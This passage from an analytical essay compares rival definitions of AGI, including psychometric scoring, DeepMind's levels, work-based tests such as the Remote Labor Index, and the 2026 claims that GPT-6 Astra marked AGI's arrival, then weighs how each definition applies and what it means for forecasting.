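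Published definitions cover this whole range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors set it at the level of a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has three grades of AGI: "weak" for average human performance, "partial" for expert performance on most tasks, and "full" for a system that does everything the most capable people can do with their minds, without help. OpenAI's definition compares machines with "humans" at most paid work. Nobody can do most jobs, so in practice this means a comparison with many specialists combined.

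Comparisons between a system and people also depend on the tools each can use. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, give the example of a test of historical knowledge, which measures search ability instead of memory if the system can search the internet. They recommend testing a system with whatever tools are built into it and giving the same tools to the people it is compared with. They treat speed as a separate measurement, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, though both can fix it.

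### A definition based on intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer to these questions. It defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

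The definition has ten areas, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a system needs 100% to be an AGI. The table gives an example from each area and the points that two OpenAI models earned:

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
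| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
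| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the narrower abilities have a pass mark. A system earns all three points for writing if its essays score at least 4 out of 6 on prompts from the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. It earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on Advanced Placement exams, which American school students take for university credit. That grade often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take the exam. The rules on tools vary by test. For example, a system may search the web when answering questions about current affairs but not when answering questions about common sense.

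This standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points for music or mental arithmetic and so fall short of the definition.

The definition specifies what to test rather than fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train for the answers, but two careful graders may arrive at different scores. Aguilera Briones praises the definition for naming its comparison group precisely and using well-established tests, but finds an important gap. The definition does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

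Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a kind of amnesia, in which a model must relearn the context in every conversation. They describe giving the model a very long text to work from as a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, and they expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

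It is unclear how the models of 2026 would score. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Long-term memory would be the most contentious area. Many current systems keep notes between sessions, and a system with good notes could answer the sample question "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" But the tests are supposed to detect the underlying ability, not a substitute for it. Burnell and colleagues' rule would allow a notebook built into the system as long as the people in the comparison had notebooks too. Graders could therefore disagree about whether to give the same system full marks or none for this question.

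The theory of human abilities does not determine the list of ten areas or their weights. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and the sense of movement. They did this because they wanted to measure minds, not bodies. If these six counted equally with the other ten and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 57% to about 36%.

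*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, so a language model without a body could not score above 50%, even with perfect reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. It separates depth, meaning how well a system performs, from breadth, meaning whether it is narrow or general. Above "No AI" there are five levels of depth:

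| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale with examples. It places Deep Blue at the virtuoso level of narrow AI and early versions of ChatGPT at the emerging level of general AI, with no system at the higher general levels. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" for the scale's second level, "Competent AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues did not require real-world deployment because legal or ethical objections might keep a capable system out of use.

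Morris told Scientific American that people appreciate how practical and empirical the definition is. But the magazine noted that the proposal did not specify which tasks to test, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human comparison group.

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most tasks, and "most" is also vague. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 40% of tasks, at the 90th on another 20%, at the 50th on 30%, and very poor at the remaining 10%. It performs at expert level or better on 60% of tasks and at competent level or better on 90%. The system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only a Competent AGI if it means at least four-fifths.

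Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to the simple division between narrow and general, tried to fill this gap with five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The fourth level requires an agent to work successfully across the majority of human "cognitive task domains". This makes breadth a matter of degree, but someone still has to decide how to divide human thought into domains before counting them.

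In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, published a more detailed framework with ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Hendrycks's list, by contrast, has a separate area for mathematics but none for attention or social skill.

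Testers give a system many tasks that have never been public, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. They then draw a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system beat on each faculty, without calculating an overall score. The procedure has no real results yet. The published profiles belong to three imaginary systems, and good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

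Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about the usual figure for human mental tests, only one person in eleven would score that high. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A machine that was average on every faculty would therefore be a better all-rounder than most people.

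### Why the method of averaging matters

Suppose one machine scores 90% in each of Hendrycks's ten areas, while another scores 100% in nine and 0% in the tenth. Both have an arithmetic mean of 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 90% for the first machine but 0% for the second, because one of its scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten scores, but they warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They therefore advise reporting all ten results along with the total.

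Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a system's weakest part can limit everything it does. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. We raise each score to some power p, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the power. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest areas. For a machine with 100% in nine areas and 10% in the tenth, they give:

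| Average | p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 91% |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 87% |
| Geometric | 0 (as a limit) | 79% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 53% |
| Lowest score | minus infinity (as a limit) | 10% |

To avoid picking a single value of p, Fourati takes the average height of the curve as p goes from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give.) Of the two machines above with the same arithmetic mean, the one with equal scores would get 90% and the one with a zero would get a little under 40%.

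The general idea is sensible, but the exact numbers depend on how the formula handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero, yet Fourati reports 16% because his formula replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. Using Hendrycks's published scores, a replacement of one millionth of full marks gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%, while a replacement of 1% gives 39%. The measure is therefore very sensitive to a difference that no memory test could detect.

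Fourati also points out that his scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. For example, a version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance and he compares only two models.

The choice of average does not affect which systems meet Hendrycks's definition, because scores cannot exceed 100% and every kind of average reaches 100% only when all ten areas do. But the choice does affect how far away AGI seems. Fourati considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0% to 30%. With Hendrycks's scores, the arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. The choice would also matter to anyone who set the threshold at 90% instead of 100%, since the machine with no memory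 would pass on the arithmetic mean but fail on the geometric mean.

Requiring human-level performance in every area also answers an objection that Hendrycks had raised. Seven months before his definition was published, he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the term "AGI" was "not very useful", because abilities would arrive at different times and there would be no clear finish line. Under the later definition, a system becomes AGI when it reaches the human level in the last area. By then its other abilities may be far above that level, so "human-level" would describe only its weakest ones. For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

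### Paid work as the test

Other definitions are based on whether machines can do people's jobs rather than on mental abilities. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which programs would pass by being able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include cleaner and roofer's helper as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so a machine would need a body to pass.

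A set of specialised machines, one for each job, could pass the test without any of them being general. Nilsson did not want engineers to pass it this way. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote his call for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests making the test more definite by listing important jobs and setting an exam for each. It acknowledges that this is a bit unfair, because probably no human could pass them all. An unusually able person might pass nearly any one of them after a lifetime of training for it, and an AGI should be able to train much faster.

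OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose 60 people do manual work for $20 an hour and 40 do desk work for $50 an hour, all working the same hours. The desk workers account for 40% of the hours but 62.5% of the wages, so a machine that did only the desk work would do most of the work measured by wages but less than half measured by hours. "Outperform" is also unclear, since it might mean better work, cheaper work or both.

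OpenAI has since given the idea less prominence, though the definition in its charter has not changed. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as dealing more with present concerns and less with a future AGI. Tech Trenches reports that in September OpenAI's president, speaking to Axios, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

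### Whether valuable work is a moving target

The charter does not specify when the work has to be valuable. Before industrialisation most people farmed, and *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* describes how ploughs, better crops and other inventions gradually reduced the labour farming required. If the list of valuable work had been fixed in 1700, farm machinery would now do much of it, though not autonomously. People moved to other work, much of which did not exist in 1700.

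Automation also changes what work is worth. Imagine an economy that spends $100 on work, of which machines learn to do $80 worth. Competition then cuts the price of that work to a tenth. If people buy the same amount as before, they now pay $8 for it and still pay $20 for the rest. The machines' share of valuable work has fallen from 80% to 8/28, or about 29%, although they can do exactly what they could do before. (If lower prices led people to buy much more of it, the share would fall less.)

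If the definition changes over time, machines could keep improving without ever doing "most" of the work, because value would keep shifting to whatever only people could do. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise as well as eliminate jobs, and they find it very hard to predict which occupations will gain.

Nilsson also noticed that many jobs would disappear without ever being automated, as making buggy whips did. He therefore required only that machines be *capable* of doing the jobs. This helps, but the test still needs a list of jobs. The best solution is to fix the list at a date, for example all paid work in 2018, weighted by wages that year. The list would gradually become outdated, but people could at least agree on whether a machine had passed.

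### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly tests AI on paid work. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include video production, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each consists of the client's instructions, any files needed for the work, and the result the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

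An AI agent receives the instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects in which the AI's work passes.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a record of 15.8% by July 2026, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of that gain came from better software around the models. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

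Progress has been very fast, but the index covers only part of what people are paid to do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded some work that was hard to judge on their platform, including programming the parts of websites that users don't see. The final projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork.

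Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. In most jobs, people also have to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and adjust the plan when circumstances change. They conclude that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

The automation rate also counts a cheap project as much as an expensive one. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half are together worth at most $24,000, out of a total of over $140,000. An agent that completed only those projects would have an automation rate of 50% but would have done no more than about a sixth of the work by value. Mazeika and colleagues separately report dollars earned, a measure closer to the wording of OpenAI's charter.

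A different selection of work can give a very different result. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 areas of industry. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, about twice their rates on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests measure valuable work, but their results differ so much that neither can represent "most economically valuable work".

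The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Each project has its own specialist, and together the freelancers score 100% by definition. One person who had to do all 240 projects, from animation to architecture, would probably fail at most of them. A score of 41.3% is therefore well below what humans achieve collectively, but may be far above what any one person could achieve. Hendrycks, who worked on both the index and the psychometric definition, calls AI that meets the collective standard "economy-level" and AI that meets the individual standard "human-level".

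### Is a human threshold too human-centred?

One drawback of human standards is that machines need not resemble people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, like Mitchell, warns that tests designed for people can mislead when machines take them. He adds that new technology often transforms a process instead of taking over a person's part in it, so comparing a machine with people may be a poor guide to how useful it will be.

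The psychometric definition is especially vulnerable to this criticism. It awards 1% for keeping a musical beat and another 1% for judging simple musical patterns, so a machine that could cure diseases and run a factory but had no sense of rhythm would not be an AGI under this definition. Machines also have abilities for which human performance provides no standard. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving distance with lasers and producing images directly, and they expect more to appear. They also think some human faculties may not matter for machines.

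The usual reply is that people are the best example available. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues regard human abilities as a key reference point. This is a good reason to study people when deciding what to test. Without an example, a list of abilities would be guesswork, and psychologists know much more about human memory and reasoning than about possible alien minds.

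Humans are an example of general intelligence, but that is a stronger reason to study them than to put the threshold at their level. An engineer could study birds to learn what flight involves without requiring an aircraft to land on a branch before it counts as flying. The human level matters because people want to know when a machine could do what they do, and answering that requires a comparison with people. The best comparison group depends on who is asking. An employer needs to know how a machine compares with the people who would otherwise do the job, while a psychologist may be more interested in the median adult.

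## Applying rival definitions to the AI systems of 2026

Several people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Their claims are a good test of the concept, because a usable definition should let others work out whether the claims were true, or at least what evidence is missing.

### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful of these claims came in February, when four professors at the University of California San Diego, from fields including philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that language models already had general intelligence. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made much the same argument in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They predicted that people would one day regard the chatbots of that time as the first AGIs, just as they now regard ENIAC, built in 1945,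 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Erika Johnson summarised the professors' argument for their university, and Daily Nous quotes parts of it. It has five steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence. (Chen and colleagues assume this and set aside the view that nobody has it.)
2. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond any person's.
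3. We judge whether people have it from what they say and do. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models supply more evidence of this kind than we demand of people.
5. Therefore they have general intelligence.

The evidence for the fourth step comes in three tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Do models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
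| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few people meet it |

For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the real people to be human. The last step is an inference to the best explanation. A mechanic reasons this way when concluding that the battery is flat because the engine won't start and the lights are dim. Other explanations are possible, but a flat battery accounts for both symptoms.

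One of the many objections Chen and colleagues answer is that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. This is a good reply if intelligence is what a system can do. But under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so the reply works only for people who have already rejected that definition.

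Another objection is that models act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that always answered accurately but never spoke first would still be intelligent. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.

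Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics mention tasks that involve moving, they reply that requiring these is an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous article, found something "shifty" in this reply, since the definition was already based on humans. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then someone has to decide which tasks to exclude.

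Another problem with this definition is that, like OpenAI's, it describes more than any single person could do. Chen and colleagues must therefore mean the range of one ordinary person, and Chen confirms this in a summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Read this way, the argument is fairly strong, but it sets a much lower standard than most definitions in use.

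### Whether test results show general intelligence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, replied in *Nature* with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, and they posted a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Benchmarks isolate particular skills, and companies increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. In medical studies the paper cites, models kept giving correct answers when key information was missing, presumably by using some other clue, and became unstable after small changes to the questions.

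They add that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that showed people, even when the photographs were new to them, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

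This shows that benchmark success could occur without general intelligence. Chen and colleagues don't deny that. They claim only that general intelligence best explains many results taken together. To defeat the argument, Marcus and his co-authors need a better explanation, and familiarity with the tests is a serious candidate. If it is right, models should do badly on tasks that are really new to them. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores, all below 1%, fitted that prediction, but GPT-6 Astra's success on the same games six months later did not.

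Their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also dismiss the solutions that models had found to open mathematical problems by early 2026 as mostly recombinations of known techniques, but AI has since solved much harder problems.

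Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that economic definitions came later. Legg and Goertzel's circle did use it that way, but Gubrud's earlier definition was partly about industrial and military work, so neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the term's original meaning.

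*Turing cycles*, a post on a philosophy blog, finds fault with the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It argues that such intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, and that AI therefore has it in one sense but not in another.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes both remarks from a report in The New Stack. When asked which model people might come to see as the arrival of AGI, Brockman said, "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" and personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left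 users to decide whether it had.

Brockman had been just as imprecise about AGI in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was more dismissive. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026) that he had recently called AGI a very poorly defined term at best on a podcast, and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

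On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) gives the full post, the rest of which is about the Nvidia chips that trained the model and the 400,000 more to come. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That investment is a reason to check Huang's claim, though it does not make the claim false.

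The claim is hard to check because, as the AGI Society observed a few days later, neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. According to The Next Web, Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the article gives that definition as "systems generally smarter than humans", which is not what the charter says. Even if he meant the charter's definition, he did not report that anyone had measured Astra against most economically valuable work.

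Huang has used at least two definitions. According to Fox Business, he and Nvidia have defined AGI as a system that gets top-tier scores on professional exams in many fields. In March, as Fortune (2026) reported, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, before hedging about whether the company would have to stay that successful. If he was right in March, AGI cannot have arrived with Astra in September, unless he had changed the definition.

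### Tests passed, failed and never run

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace test. In the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI, so the scores can't be counted as passes or failures. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is supposed to be general.

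Many of the older tests have not been run on Astra. For Turing's game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra would need a robot to attempt the coffee test. An untried test is not evidence either way, though enthusiasts and sceptics both tend to assume the result they expect.

It also matters which system produced a result. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the solution. Chen and colleagues' argument is weak for a similar reason, because it combines results from different models. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, but other models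 won the olympiad medals. A company's models can together cover a very wide range of tasks even if no single model does.

The AGI Society's list also includes a test with a real pass mark. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels:

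- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

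Marcus and Brundage have bet on whether AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task nobody has attempted if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The successes can come from more than one system, but not from ten completely separate ones. The tasks involve no physical action, partly because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in hardware.

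On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was his opinion, not a ruling by the judges, so these tests too are better described as undecided than as failed. Two of the tasks already look within reach. Astra learned nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, though these are much simpler than most video games. It also formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, though the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics.

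Hardly any human could reach the pass mark of eight points. A system that could do everything on the first two levels would score six and need two more points from the last level. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The objection would be fair if the list were a definition of AGI, but Marcus and Brundage said only that eight points would be strong evidence, and failing such a test may show little.

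### One claim under several definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published a procedure, called DAF-AGI, for working out how much a claim of arrival depends on the definition behind it. It sorts definitions into five families according to what they count as an achievement, and rates a typical member of each on five criteria:

- **Test:** whether competent people could agree on the result of a test.
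- **Breadth:** whether the definition requires a wide range of abilities that nobody can adjust after seeing the results.
- **Autonomy:** whether it specifies if the system has to act on its own initiative. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or standard to compare the system with.
- **Stability:** whether results from different years remain comparable.

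| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
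| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position holds that no single definition is possible or desirable, so it has no threshold to rate. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that verdict, who can check it and who may change the rules.

Aguilera Briones then applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under the first family of definitions, but only if one accepts that the chosen tasks are broad enough. It could not be certified under the levels, the mental tests or the learning tests, and it could not be judged under the work-based definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour on a large scale.

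The claim refers to a well-educated adult, the standard in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but compares the adult and the machine one task at a time, so it is weaker than it sounds. A machine could beat an educated adult at 90 tasks out of 100 and still fall far short of that adult overall if one of the other ten was remembering the previous day's events.

That diagnosis is convincing, but the ratings deserve less confidence. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring alone, and says that others need to repeat the exercise before it counts as validated. The evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Results such as Astra's mean that at least the verdict on learning should be reassessed.

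Good ratings also do not settle which definition to use. The mental tests and the learning tests have identical ratings, yet a system that excels at learning new games but has no lasting memory of its own would do well on the learning tests and badly on the mental tests.

### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Here is how the main definitions apply to Astra:

| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | Missing evidence |
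|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth like an individual person's | Yes | None that they would require |
| Morris and colleagues: at least the median skilled adult on most tasks | Undecided | An agreed list of tasks, with human results for each |
| ARC Prize: learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Undecided | Tests of learning outside small games, such as learning a job over several months |
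| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's level in all ten areas | Probably not | Published scores, and a ruling on whether saved notes count as memory |
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No | A fixed list of work, though this is unlikely to change the answer |
| Legg and Hutter: expected success over all computable environments | No answer | A threshold |

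Of the rival definitions, OpenAI's is the one Astra most clearly fails to meet. Astra completed only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a freelancer's standard, and it cannot do physical work without a robot.

Some of the disagreement in this table is about facts, and more measurement would settle it. For example, Marcus expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", which people can test by giving Astra such tasks. Some is about thresholds, such as how many tasks make up "most" or why the bet requires eight successes and not six, and a convention would settle it.

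Most of the disagreement between Chen and Marcus would remain whichever way the judges rule. If they decide at the end of 2027 that AI can do only five of the ten tasks, Chen and colleagues would have no reason to retract their claim, because most people could not do eight of them either. If the judges instead count eight successes, Marcus has agreed to treat that as strong evidence of generality, but Chen and colleagues thought the evidence was sufficient almost two years earlier. Chen and colleagues want to know whether machines have the kind of intelligence that any ordinary person has, while Marcus wants to know whether people can rely on machines in situations that nobody prepared them for. Both questions are reasonable, and their answers can differ for the same machine.

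What Brockman and Huang said in September is harder to assess because they didn't define AGI, so no result could count against it. Huang's claim in March was testable because it used building a billion-dollar company as the standard. That is an odd test of general intelligence, but anyone can check whether an AI has passed it.

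## Whether the concept can support forecasts

A forecast needs an event that two people would later agree had or had not happened. "AGI will arrive by 2027" doesn't meet this condition until someone picks a definition of AGI, just as "It will rain in Paris tomorrow" doesn't meet it until someone picks a weather station.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in public a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. One prediction for 2027 in the latest edition is that a team of AIs, setting its own research agenda, will beat research led by people with the same time and computing power. A fair contest could settle that. Another prediction is "AGI 2027." Whoever grades it will have to choose a definition first, and that choice will probably decide the grade.

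Pooling several people's forecasts makes the problem worse. Suppose four forecasters agree about the future. They expect AI to do most desk work by 2030 and machines to do every job, including plumbing and surgery, by 2060. Two call the first event AGI, and the other two call the second event AGI. Their forecasts for AGI are therefore 2030, 2030, 2060 and 2060, and the median is 2045, a year in which none of them expects anything special. If a fifth forecaster with the same expectations joins them, the median becomes either 2030 or 2060, depending only on how that person uses the term.

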